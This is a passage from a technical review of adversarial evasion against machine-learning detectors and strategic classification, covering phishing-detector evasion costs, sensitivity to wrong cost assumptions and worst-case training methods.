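| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic | 4 | 8 |

A strict version of the schedule forbids the attacker from moving an infrastructure feature to +1. In both versions the attacker can spend at most 18 units on a site.

They trained four types of detector on three-quarters of the sites. From the rest, they took 300 phishing sites that all four detectors had flagged and ran uniform-cost search on each. The median search took 0.3 seconds with all 30 features. They also trained detectors on smaller sets of features, including a set of eight that mostly measure infrastructure.

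| Detector | Accuracy, 30 features | Median minimal evasion cost | Changes made to the top three features | Accuracy, 8 features | No affordable evasion, 8 features, strict schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% | 90.0% | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% | 89.9% | 17% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% | 90.4% | 19% |

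XGBoost made fewer than half as many errors as logistic regression on unaltered sites, but the median evasion cost was 2 for both, equal to the cost of fully correcting one surface feature. Most changes involved three features. For the gradient-boosted trees, these measure where the page's links lead, where its form sends data and whether it has a trusted certificate.

A survival curve gives more detail than the median. For each budget B, it shows the share of detected sites whose minimal evasion cost exceeds B. With all 30 features, 22–28% of sites survived a budget of 2, depending on the detector, and 2–3% survived a budget of 4. With the eight features and the strict schedule, 42% survived a budget of 2 and 19% survived a budget of 4. Above a budget of 4, the curve stayed almost flat because most of the remaining sites had no permitted evasion.

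The strict schedule had almost no effect on the detectors with 30 features, because the attacker could still use cheap surface changes. It helped with the eight-feature set because the only important cheap change left was improving the certificate. Sites that already had a fully trusted certificate couldn't make that change, and some of them couldn't evade the tree-based detectors at all. However, using eight features instead of 30 lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points.

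Choosing features by how hard they are to change is an older idea. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, proposes selecting features by how well the detector performs at equilibrium. In a simulation that penalized both kinds of error equally, an attacker who could alter its inputs without losing profit raised its average gain from 0.19 to 0.50. When changes reduced its profit even moderately, it could reach only 0.20. The paper gives the example of spam filters that check the sender's IP address, which is harder to change than an email's wording.

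### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the similar results with what they call a cost floor. Suppose that, for 31 of every 100 detected sites, a single change costing 1 gets the site past the detector. The minimal evasion cost can't exceed the cost of a change that works, so it is at most 1 for at least those 31 sites. If the share is half or more, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most 1.

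This is close to a restatement of the definition. It also doesn't explain the median of 2, because Allagan and colleagues found that only 31% of sites could evade at the minimum cost of 1 with all 30 features. Even that share may be too high for the tree-based detectors, since the study's quartiles imply that at most about a quarter of sites could evade each of them at a cost of 1. The minimum cost determined the median only for a set of seven surface features, where 62% of sites could evade at a cost of 1, making the median 1.

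In the experiment, four common training methods, none designed to resist evasion, all produced detectors that relied on features an attacker can change at low cost. This doesn't establish the broader conclusion of Allagan and colleagues, that no type of detector can do better unless the features or costs change. The share at the floor was measured on particular detectors, and a different detector could have a lower one. For example, a detector could take all 30 features as input and give the surface features no weight. The attacker's low-cost changes would then achieve nothing, although the detector would probably be less accurate.

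### Changing the cost table

Since the costs rest on judgement, Allagan and colleagues repeated the search with different ones. These results are for the gradient-boosted trees.

| Change to the costs | Median minimal evasion cost | Changes made to the top three features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 89% |
| Surface costs doubled | 4 | 87% |
| Surface costs quadrupled | 8 | 82% |
| Semi-domain or infrastructure costs halved or doubled | 2 | 88–90% |
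| Every cost varied at random by up to 20% | 2 | 88% |
| Certificate treated as semi-domain, 30 features | 2 | 84% |
| Certificate treated as semi-domain, 8 features | 3 | 95% |

The median depends directly on the surface costs. If a site is worth 3 units to the attacker, the median site would evade detection under the original table but not under the table with doubled surface costs. Allagan and colleagues don't include a gain, so we can't tell from their median whether evasion is worthwhile.

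The finding that 17–19% of sites cannot evade within budget also depends on the costs assigned. If correcting an infrastructure feature costs 8, every site can evade within the budget of 18, and the 17–19% appears only when that cost is infinite. The strict schedule's assumption of infinite cost won't hold for every attacker, because one who buys an old domain or breaks into an established website may get good infrastructure features within a day.

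Other conclusions depend on the ranking of costs. Halving or doubling the infrastructure costs did not change the median, because surface changes remained cheaper. Moving the certificate into a more expensive group raised the median for the eight-feature detector, which has few other cheap features. With 30 features, the attacker switched to another surface change. The 20% variation barely tests the ranking, because it never makes a surface change more expensive than a change in another group. The median stayed at 2 in that test, presumably because of rounding, since the variation alters almost every cost.

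Allagan and colleagues attribute the attacker's concentration on three features to both their low cost and their strong influence on the detector's verdict. When surface costs are quadrupled, one surface step costs 4, the same as an infrastructure step and more than a semi-domain step. The attacker still made 82% of its changes to the same three features, which shows how much their influence matters. A defender could therefore have identified these features without knowing the exact costs.

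These tests can't correct for what the data and the cost model leave out. The dataset dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. The cost model adds waiting times together, but a domain can age while its traffic grows, so the model may overstate the cost of changing several infrastructure features. Allagan and colleagues argue that a real attacker has more options than the one they model, which would only lower the minimal evasion cost. That is true if the attacker can make every change the model allows. If correcting one feature breaks the page or makes it less convincing, the true cost could be higher.

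### Flat curves

If a detector's accuracy stops falling as the attacker's budget rises, the detector may be robust, or the search for evasions may have stopped too early. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) used a limited search in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* to test intrusion detectors for networked devices such as cameras and sensors. Each feature change cost one unit, and they set the budget as a share of the number of features.

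One undefended detector was 99.6% accurate when the attacker's budget was 5%, too small to allow a single change. At 10%, its accuracy fell to 83.4% and stayed there for budgets up to 100%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained detector of the same type fell from 99.3% to 98.5% as the budget grew, then also stayed level.

The search caused both plateaus. It moved one feature at a time up or down by a fifth of its range and kept the change only if the detector's verdict became wrong. One successful change was enough, and the search undid each failed change before trying the next feature, so it never combined two changes. Every budget from 10% upwards therefore produced the same altered inputs. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau reflects the limited search, yet they describe the hardened detectors as highly resilient. The test also reused records from the detectors' training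 data.

Other curves are flat because the detector really does withstand the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested network intrusion detectors against an attacker who could change 42 of 82 features, each within a set limit. At the widest limit, which lets a typical feature change about fivefold, a random forest still detected 99.8% of altered attacks and XGBoost detected 99.3%, but a convolutional neural network detected only 18.7%.

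To check that the search hadn't missed successful changes, Zaro applied Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method to a sample of attacks. It proved that at least 98.8% of them had no permitted evasion against the random forest, and at least 99.3% had none against XGBoost. One possible reason, which Zaro didn't test, is that the trees rely on features the attacker couldn't change, such as the server's responses. The proof depends on the list of permitted changes being right.

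### What an evaluation should report

A defender should report a survival curve that includes the inputs with no evasion within the attacker's budget, and state separately how many malicious inputs get past the detector unaltered. The gradient-boosted phishing detector caught 93.2% of unaltered phishing sites, and about 22% of those it caught had no evasion within a budget of 2. If every attacker had that budget and always found an evasion when one existed within it, the detector would catch only about 21% of all phishing sites (0.932 × 0.22).

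Detectors should be compared at more than one budget, because their ranking can change with the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that varying the budget on one image benchmark moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. The comparison should also include accuracy and false positives on unaltered inputs, since a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade.

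The report should name the search method and say whether it was exact. If an exact search runs out of time on some inputs, the defender can give a range by counting those inputs first as successful evasions and then as failed ones. For inexact searches, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking that more computing time doesn't produce more evasions, and increasing the attacker's budget until every attack succeeds. The second check would have revealed the plateau in Nwokoye and colleagues' results. If some inputs have no permitted evasion, success will never reach 100%, and only an exact method can confirm that this is the reason for a plateau.

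Readers also need the full cost table, the reasons for each cost and the changes the model forbids. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 13 addressed all three constraints it examined: which features an attacker can change, which values are valid and how features depend on one another. Sensitivity tests should vary the ranking of costs as well as their size, and allow at least one change that the main analysis forbids.

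To predict who will evade, the defender must compare each input's minimal evasion cost with its gain, rather than compare the averages. Suppose one site costs 1 to disguise and is worth 5, while another costs 5 and is worth 1. Only the first site's owner will evade, but the average cost and the average gain are both 3, so comparing them would suggest that attackers break even.

All these figures describe altered versions of known attacks, so the defender should test new kinds of attack separately. Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, and on average the random forest detected 76.2% of the missing family and XGBoost only 40.2%. Both models had resisted almost every altered version of the attacks in their training data.

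## What happens when the assumed costs are wrong

A defender usually learns how accurate its cost estimates were only after attackers have responded to the detector. To see the effect of an error, suppose a detector gives each input a single score and flags every score above a threshold t. Benign and malicious inputs are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign inputs and 4 for malicious ones. Honest senders never alter their inputs, but an attacker can lower its score by at most r before the cost exceeds the gain. This limit, the attacker's reach, is the gain divided by the cost per point, so a defender who underestimates the cost overestimates the reach.

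An attacker gets through if its original score is at most t + r. For the detector, this is the same as if every malicious score had moved r points closer to the benign ones. The detector therefore makes the fewest errors when t is (4 − r)/2, halfway between 0 and 4 − r.

A defender who assumes a reach of 1 sets the threshold at 1.5 and expects to flag 6.7% of benign inputs and miss 6.7% of malicious ones. The table shows what happens for different values of the true reach.

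| True reach | False positives | Misses | Average error | Best threshold | Average error at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% | 1 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 69.1% | 37.9% | 0.5 | 30.9% |

If the true reach is 2, misses are more than four times what the defender expected, and the average error is 12.1 percentage points above the forecast. Most of that excess, 9.2 points, would have remained even with the best threshold, and the other 2.9 points come from choosing the wrong one. If the true reach is 0, the detector does better than the defender expected, but it flags 6.7% of benign inputs, whereas a threshold of 2 would have flagged only 2.3%.

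A wrong cost assumption can hurt the defender's forecast more than its choice of threshold, and the difference is larger when attacks are rare. If one input in ten is malicious and all errors count equally, the best threshold is (4 − r)/2 + ln 9/(4 − r). A defender who assumes a reach of 1 sets the threshold at 2.23 and expects to get 3.4% of inputs wrong. If the true reach is 2, it gets 7.1% wrong, compared with 7.0% at the best threshold. The cost error barely affects the choice of threshold, but the defender expects 22% of attacks to get through when 59% do. That matters if the defender uses the forecast to decide whether to buy a second detector.

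### The worst case

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that no error in the costs is small enough to be safe for every population. Their result comes from strategic classification, where everyone may adjust, not only attackers. For any two cost functions with different cost matrices, and any share ε up to one half, there is a population for which each cost function has a perfect linear classifier. However, a classifier that is perfect under the first cost misclassifies a share ε of that population under the second, and one that is perfect under the second misclassifies a share 1 − ε under the first.

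In the theorem as printed, this last error also occurs under the second cost, where the classifier makes no errors by assumption. The published conference version has the same misprint, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's proof shows that they mean the first cost.

The construction places the two groups very close together. Suppose 90% of loan applicants are undeserving and all score 49.9, while the deserving 10% all score 50.1. Everyone can profitably add up to 10 points, so a cut-off of 60 sorts them perfectly, because the undeserving can reach only 59.9 and the deserving can reach 60.1. If each point costs about 5% less than the lender assumed, everyone can add 10.5 points. The undeserving then reach 60.4, and the lender accepts all of them, which gives it an error rate of 90%. If each point costs about 5% more, everyone can add only 9.5 points. The deserving then reach only 59.6, and the lender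 rejects all of them.

This requires the gap between the groups (0.2 points here) to be smaller than the error in the reach (0.5 here), so a smaller cost error requires groups that are closer together. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that the damage shrinks gradually as the population departs from their construction, so it doesn't depend on one exact arrangement. But when scores are spread out, as real ones usually are, an error of half a point affects only people near the cut-off. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but it doesn't show that small errors usually do much harm.

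### A more typical population

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's other result uses two normally distributed groups of equal size, much like the score example, except that everyone adjusts. Let D be half the distance between the group means and e the error in the assumed reach, both in standard deviations. Compared with a classifier built on the true cost, the error rate rises by

Φ(D) − ½[Φ(D − e) + Φ(D + e)],

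where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With many features, e is the most a person will spend, multiplied by the error in the dual norm of the classifier's weights, after scaling the weights to length one.

The formula follows from the position of the threshold. When everyone adjusts by the same amount, the best classifier moves its threshold by that amount and makes the same errors as if nobody had adjusted. If the assumed cost is wrong, the threshold is off by e. Accuracy then rises from Φ(D) to Φ(D + e) for one group and falls from Φ(D) to Φ(D − e) for the other. The fall is larger than the rise because the normal curve is higher between D − e and D than between D and D + e.

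In the score example, D is 2, and a perfectly informed classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong.

| Error in reach, e | Added error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 46.6 |

When the error e in the reach is small, the harm grows with the square of e, so halving e cuts the harm to about a quarter. A small error in the reach therefore does little damage, but a slightly wrong cost can make the reach very wrong.

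### Cheap features

The farthest an attacker can profitably move a feature is the gain divided by the cost per unit, so the same error in the assumed cost changes this limit more when the true cost is low. With a gain of 1, the limit is 1 unit for a feature that costs 1 per unit and 100 units for a feature that costs 0.01. If the defender assumes each cost is 0.005 lower than it is, the defender overestimates the first limit by about 0.005 units and the second by 100.

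In this example, two features separate the groups equally well, with D still equal to 2. Changing them costs the attacker 0.5 and 2 per unit, and the total cost is a weighted L2 distance. With a gain of 1, the true reach is 1.46. The table gives the added error from misjudging one cost while getting the other right.

| Assumed costs | Assumed reach | Added error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
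| 0.25 and 2 | 2.85 | 11.3 |
| 0.75 and 2 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 and 1.75 | 1.47 | Less than 0.001 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.58 | 0.08 |

Halving the cost of the low-cost feature does about 140 times as much harm as halving the cost of the high-cost one. For the low-cost feature, an estimate that is 0.25 too low does ten times as much harm as one that is 0.25 too high, because the inverse of the cost rises steeply as the cost approaches zero.

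In a detection game, where only attackers adjust, underestimating their costs causes more false alarms, while overestimating them lets through more attacks than the defender expects. Suppose the detector keeps equal weights on the two features. If the defender assumes the cheap feature's cost is 0.25 when it is actually 0.5, the detector flags 28% of benign inputs, compared with 10% at the best threshold. If the defender assumes 0.5 when the cost is actually 0.25, 55% of attacks get through instead of the expected 10%.

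Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find that the added error can climb quickly towards 50 percentage points as the number of features grows. In their examples, costs fall towards zero from one feature to the next. A single feature can have the same effect if its cost is low enough. If people can shift their scores by 500 points, setting the cost 1% too low puts the threshold off by about 5 points, which adds 48 percentage points of error. Such a classifier works only if everyone moves by almost exactly the predicted amount. In a detection game it wouldn't work even with the right cost, because attackers could move 500 points while honest senders stayed put. A defender would do better to drop such a feature than to measure its cost more precisely.

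### When a low estimate is safe

Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on attackers' costs, because a system that is robust against attackers with those costs is also robust against attackers with higher ones. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that deliberately low estimates can fail. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about who adapts to the classifier.

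If only attackers change their inputs, a defender who assumes a lower bound on the cost of every change and an upper bound on the gain will not underestimate how many attacks any fixed detector misses. This is because any attacker who can profitably evade the detector in reality can also do so in the model. Honest inputs stay the same, so the false positive rate is exactly as predicted.

When everyone adjusts, the false positive rate also depends on the costs. The table shows the score example under both assumptions, with an assumed reach of 1. The best threshold is 1.5 if only attackers adjust and 1 if everyone does.

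| True reach | Only attackers adjust: false positives | Only attackers adjust: misses | Everyone adjusts: false positives | Everyone adjusts: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

The top row is the cautious case, where the defender underestimated the cost. If only attackers adjust, neither error rate exceeds the forecast. If everyone was expected to adjust, false positives are seven times the forecast, because the defender made the threshold stricter, expecting honest people to lower their scores to meet it.

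*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a study of strategic classification with people who don't always respond rationally, calls this over-defense. It gives a lower limit on the added error among people who stay put when the model predicted they would move. The limit is the share of these people for whom moving would have changed the classifier's decision, minus twice the classifier's error rate if they had all moved. In the top row, 7.9% of people have scores between 1 and 2, where moving would have changed the decision, and the planned error rate was 2.3%. The limit is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, and the actual increase is 5.7. The calculation is the same whether people stay put because moving costs more than the defender assumed or because they don't know it would help.

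Some honest senders also adjust their messages, such as businesses that reword their newsletters to get past spam filters. A defender who assumes a low cost for attackers and a high one for honest senders can still guarantee that misses and false positives both stay at or below the forecast. The simplest high cost is an infinite one, which means assuming that honest senders don't adjust at all.

The lower bound also has to hold for the total cost of a change, not just for the cost of changing each feature. An additive formula can exceed the true total even when every feature cost is right, because it overestimates the cost of substitutes and of edits that change many features at once. An infinite cost is a valid lower bound only if the change is impossible. The argument doesn't cover detectors designed to recognize one predicted edit, such as Dalvi and colleagues' adapted filter.

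### What caution costs

A low cost estimate can be safe and still produce a poor detector. In the score example, suppose only attackers adjust and their true reach is 1.

| Assumed reach | Threshold | False positives | Misses | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

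Overestimating the attacker's reach by 1 point gives the same average error as underestimating it by 1 point, but the errors affect different people. Overestimating is the better mistake if a missed attack does more harm than a false positive, but it becomes steadily harder to justify as the assumed reach grows. Raising it from 3 to 4 flags another 19% of benign inputs to stop about 0.5% of attacks.

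The most cautious assumption is that every possible change costs the attacker nothing, which amounts to dropping all the features an attacker can alter. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, dropping them removed more than two-thirds of the loan detector's advantage over random guessing, but almost none of the Twitter detector's. A defender can measure the loss in accuracy by retraining without those features. If accuracy hardly falls, the defender can leave them out and doesn't need a cost estimate.

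### Wrong costs compared with no cost model

The lower bounds compare a classifier built on wrong costs with one built on the right costs. A defender without good estimates may care more about whether a rough cost model is better than none.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm with an incorrect cost function. The true cost combined a linear term with a squared distance, but the algorithm assumed a purely linear cost with the wrong coefficients. It had no information about the size of either error. Its classifier still beat a standard support vector machine, even when people gamed the classifier only slightly. But the support vector machine ignores gaming, so the test doesn't show how much the wrong costs reduced accuracy.

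*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the earlier version of the Kenyan phone study, allows both comparisons. It simulates a rule that sets payments based on three behaviours. The first is by far the best guide to the right payment but also the easiest to change. People who naturally do more of it can change any behaviour at a tenth of the cost to others. The loss is the average squared error in the payment. In the version with wrong costs, the researchers doubled the cost of each behaviour and ignored the links between behaviours.

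| Rule | Loss if nobody responds | Loss after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Ordinary regression, retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Ordinary regression, retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Correct costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Wrong costs, retrained once | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Wrong costs, retrained twice | 10.7 | 2.5 |

The rule built with the wrong costs avoided the very large loss that ordinary regression caused, but it lost the benefit of modelling behaviour. Under the simulation's settings, paying everyone the same average amount would give a loss of about 10, roughly the same as this rule. The rule still put too much weight on the first behaviour, at 0.66 compared with 0.50 under the correct costs.

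Retraining repaired most of the damage. Starting from the wrong costs, two rounds reduced the loss to 2.5, while ordinary regression still had a loss above 4 after three rounds. In this simulation, a rough cost model was therefore most useful as a safer starting point for retraining. Retraining doesn't help a defender who can't accept a bad first round, the situation Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study.

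The researchers chose the example to show how standard methods can fail, so the figure of 3,961 isn't typical. They also introduced both cost errors at once, so the result doesn't show which did more harm. Doubling the costs kept the three behaviours in the right order, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the defender gets the order wrong.

### Errors of scale

If every cost is wrong by the same factor, the model still predicts the right edit for each attacker who evades, but it can be wrong about who evades. In the earlier spam-filter example, evasion costs $5 and a delivered batch is worth $8. The defender could overstate all the costs by up to 60% and still correctly predict that the spammer will evade. If it doubled them, it would put the cost of evasion at $10 and wrongly expect the spammer to give up.

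The survival curve shows how much a scale error matters across many attackers. Against Allagan and colleagues' phishing detectors with all 30 features, an attacker with a budget of 2 failed on about a quarter of detected sites. If the true costs were half those in the table, the same budget would cover every change listed at up to 4, and the attacker would fail on only 2–3% of those sites. The curve for the eight-feature detectors under the strict schedule was almost flat above a budget of 4, so the same error would make little difference in that range. A defender can therefore check the curve's slope before deciding whether to put more effort into measuring costs.

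### Errors of ranking

A defender who ranks the costs in the wrong order may strengthen the wrong part of a detector. In the earlier spam filter example, with costs of $4 for dropping the product name, $6 for dropping the link and $1 for adding office text, the defender stops giving credit for office text, expecting this to raise the minimum evasion cost from $5 to $10.

Suppose the defender has swapped two of the prices, and office text actually costs $6 while dropping the link costs $1. The minimal evasion cost against the original filter is still $5, so the spammer evades it just as the defender predicted. But the spammer does so by dropping the name and the link, which also works against the new filter. Changing the filter therefore leaves the spammer's profit at $3 and blocks some genuine office email.

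The average of the three assumed costs was right, and so was the forecast for the original filter, so a defender could have noticed the mistake only by looking at which edits the spammer made. Sensitivity tests that keep the costs in the same order, like the 20% variation in the phishing study, would not reveal it either.

### Errors of form

Assuming the wrong formula for the attacker's cost is sometimes equivalent to getting the scale of the cost wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider costs that are any increasing function of a distance. When the gain is all-or-nothing, the function affects evasion only by setting the largest distance worth moving. If the true cost of moving a distance d is ln(1 + d) and the gain is 2, that distance is about 6.4. A linear cost of 0.313 per unit gives the same limit, so the two formulas predict the same evasions.

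The two cost formulas stop agreeing when the gain changes. At a gain of 4, the attacker will move up to 53.6 units under the logarithmic cost but only 12.8 under the linear one. A formula that fits past attacks well can therefore be badly wrong when the gain rises.

Choosing the wrong kind of distance is a separate problem, because the distance determines how the attacker combines features. In the earlier three-feature example, a defender who assumed the linear formula when the true cost was L∞ would expect halving the weight on feature 2 to double the cost of evasion, but the cost would rise by only a third.

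### Errors in the gain

If every attack has the same gain, an error in the gain is only an error of scale. When gains differ, using the average can hide the attacks that matter most. If evasion costs $10 and attacks are equally likely to be worth $2 or $14, half the attackers will evade, and their attacks carry seven-eighths of the total value. A model that uses the average gain of $8 predicts that nobody will evade.

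In games where both sides randomize, a small error in the attacker's assumed gain can make the predicted behaviour very wrong while changing the defender's loss much less. In the earlier app-store game, heavy faking of ad clicks earned a developer $8,000, light faking earned $2,000, and a ban cost $10,000. The store flagged 60% of apps with heavy clicking and expected 20% of attackers to fake heavily. Suppose the store keeps flagging 60%, and attackers know this.

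| True reward for heavy faking | Attackers who fake heavily | Store's loss per attacker | Lowest loss with the right reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 4.2 | 3.4 |

An error of 1 in the assumed reward, in either direction, makes the forecast of 20% useless. The store's loss is less sensitive to the error. Overestimating the reward by 1 adds 0.2 per attacker to that loss through needless false alarms, while underestimating it by 1 adds 0.8.

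### Costs that change after deployment

A defender's cost estimate can be right at first and become wrong because the detector changes the attacker's costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* models this in two stages, where the first classifier's decisions affect the cost of manipulation in the second. In experiments that combined real university admissions data with simulated behaviour, a classifier that accounted for this effect was slightly less accurate in the first stage but had a substantially lower loss over both stages and induced less manipulation. A defender who measures costs once and then chooses the most accurate detector for those costs ignores this effect.

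## Training a detector when the costs are uncertain

A defender who can't determine the attacker's costs precisely still has to deploy a detector, and there are three main ways to train one.

| Approach | What the defender needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against the worst plausible cost | A range for each cost | A wide range causes needless false positives, and a narrow one may miss the true cost |
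| Put probabilities on types of attacker | Each type's payoffs and how common it is | Rare types get through, and the probabilities may be wrong |
| Learn from responses after deployment | Repeated updates and the true labels of past inputs | Attackers respond late or hide what they can do |

In a variant of the earlier score example, benign scores average 0, malicious scores average 4, and the two are equally common. Getting through is worth $6 to the attacker. Lowering the score by one point costs either $6 or $2, so the attacker's reach is either 1 point or 3 points. As before, the best threshold is 1.5 for a reach of 1 and 0.5 for a reach of 3.

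### Guarding against the worst cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld have the defender choose an uncertainty set, a collection of cost functions that should contain the true one. The defender then looks for the linear detector that minimizes the maximum loss over the cost functions in the set, which is a minimax problem.

Their method starts from k, the largest score change the attacker can make at a cost no greater than the gain, which the defender computes with the dual norm as before. A range for each feature's cost gives a range for k. Consider the earlier detector with weights of 3, 2 and 1, unit costs of 6, 2 and 2, a weighted L2 distance and a gain of 5. If the cost of feature 2 could be from 1 to 4, k lies between 4.3 and 10.6 points. If instead the cost of feature 1 could be from 3 to 12, k lies between 5.7 and 7.5. Both costs are uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, but the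 defender has more reason to measure the cost of feature 2 because its uncertainty gives a wider range for k.

The next step is to choose a loss function that accounts for the attacker's response. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld score inputs in the opposite direction, so an input passes if its score s is at least zero. The standard hinge loss is max{0, 1 − s} for a benign input and max{0, 1 + s} for a malicious one, so it is zero only if the input is on the correct side of zero by at least one point. They replace s with s + k, as if everyone raised their score by the most their costs allow. A malicious input with a score of −6 then has no loss if k is 4.3 and a loss of 5.6 if k is 10.6. A benign input with the same score has a loss of 2.7 if k is 4.3 and no loss if k is 10.6, because an honest person who can raise their score that much can correct the detector's mistake. The average adjusted loss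 is never below the true error rate, so a detector with a low average also makes few errors.

For a fixed detector, the worst cost is the one whose k gives the highest total loss. Plotted against k, each input's loss is two straight segments that meet at a bend. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld sort the bends and compute the total loss at each, which takes little longer than scoring and sorting the training data. But every bend turns upwards, so the total loss is a convex function of k and its maximum is always at one end of the range. The defender therefore only has to compare the total loss at the lowest and highest k.

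In the last step, the defender updates the detector's weights by repeatedly finding the worst cost for the current weights and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss under that cost. The procedure could get stuck at a poor solution because the benign part of the loss isn't convex in the weights. Adding a penalty proportional to k fixes this if its coefficient is at least the share of benign inputs. The usual L2 penalty would have to be much larger when the attacker's cost of changing some feature is low. With the new penalty, the gap to the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so halving the gap takes about four times as many updates.

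When there is too much data to process at every update, a second algorithm works on small batches. It keeps a list of candidate costs, gives more weight to those with a high loss, and trains the detector on the weighted mixture. Because only k matters, the candidates vary along a single dimension, from the highest costs to the lowest, and their number doesn't grow rapidly as features are added.

### When only attackers adjust

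The procedure is much simpler in a detection game, where assuming low costs is the cautious choice. In this game, k appears only in the loss for malicious inputs, so the loss is convex without an extra penalty, and the defender can train once with every cost set to its lower limit.

In the two-cost example, this means setting the threshold at 0.5, which flags 30.9% of benign inputs. Suppose the $2 figure comes from one doubtful price quote and the true cost is $6. Including the $2 figure in the set then raises false positives from 6.7% to 30.9% and the average error from 6.7% to 15.7%. The upper limit of the range has no effect on the detector.

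If everyone adjusts, the same set leads to a threshold of 0, as if the reach were 2, and the average error is 8.0% under either cost. A defender who assumed the lower cost would set the threshold at −1 and get 25% of inputs wrong if the true cost was $6. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld designed their method for this setting, where it does much better than a cautious guess.

Their guarantee holds even if costs change after deployment, as long as the new costs stay within the set. They conjecture, but don't prove, that performance worsens gradually if the true cost is outside it. The method also needs a distance-based cost, which excludes the equivalence-class cost for substitutes. Their paper includes no experiments.

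### An earlier worst-case method

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, had already proposed minimizing the loss under the worst cost in a set. They replace each person's sudden jump across the threshold with a smooth approximation so that they can train the classifier using gradients. Their approach is more flexible because it can handle a neural network, provided the score is linear in the features people can change, but they don't prove that training finds the best classifier.

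A test of the idea used artificial data with two features and a squared-distance cost. The true cost coefficient was 0.5 for each feature, the classifier's designer believed it was 2, and the uncertainty set ran from 0.3 to 3.7.

| Training | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|
| Assumed cost of 2 | 74% |
| Worst cost in the set | 91% |
| True cost | About 100% |

Worst-case training recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost by assuming the wrong attacker cost. However, the set of costs used in training included the true cost, and the experiment tried only one true cost, so the result provides little evidence about how the method performs with a badly chosen set.

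They also reran Hardt and colleagues' test of an algorithm that assumes the wrong cost formula. The algorithm was about 69% accurate when the squared-distance term it ignored was close to zero, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, as that term grew. A classifier that ignored gaming altogether got about 54%, and one trained on the correct formula got about 80%. Training on a wrong formula looks much worse here than in Hardt and colleagues' own test, which suggests that an uncertainty set should include different formulas as well as different prices.

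### Putting probabilities on attackers

Worst-case training treats the $2 cost the same way whether it is likely or barely credible. A prior, which is a probability for each possibility, lets the defender take the difference into account. Let p be the probability that the cost is $2. Raising the threshold t slightly spares some benign inputs and lets through some malicious ones, and the two effects balance when

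(1 − p)e^(3t − 4.5) + pe^(t − 0.5) = 1.

The table gives the results if only attackers adjust.

| Probability that the cost is $2 | Best threshold | False positives | Misses if the cost is $6 | Misses if the cost is $2 | Expected average error | Same, with worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 7.5% | 5.9% | 66.9% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
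| 50% | 1.05 | 14.6% | 2.6% | 52.1% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

A 10% chance that the attacker has the low cost barely changes the detector's threshold. The detector's best response is mostly to tolerate an unlikely but capable attacker, because stopping it would mean flagging too many honest people.

The 10% can mean two things. One attacker in ten may have the low cost, in which case 12% of attacks will get through. Or all attackers may have the same cost, and the defender gives the low one a 10% chance. The best threshold is the same in both cases, but in the second, 66.9% of attacks will get through if the cost is low and 5.9% if it isn't. A defender who couldn't survive 66.9% of attacks getting through shouldn't choose a detector by its average error.

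### Games with several types of attacker

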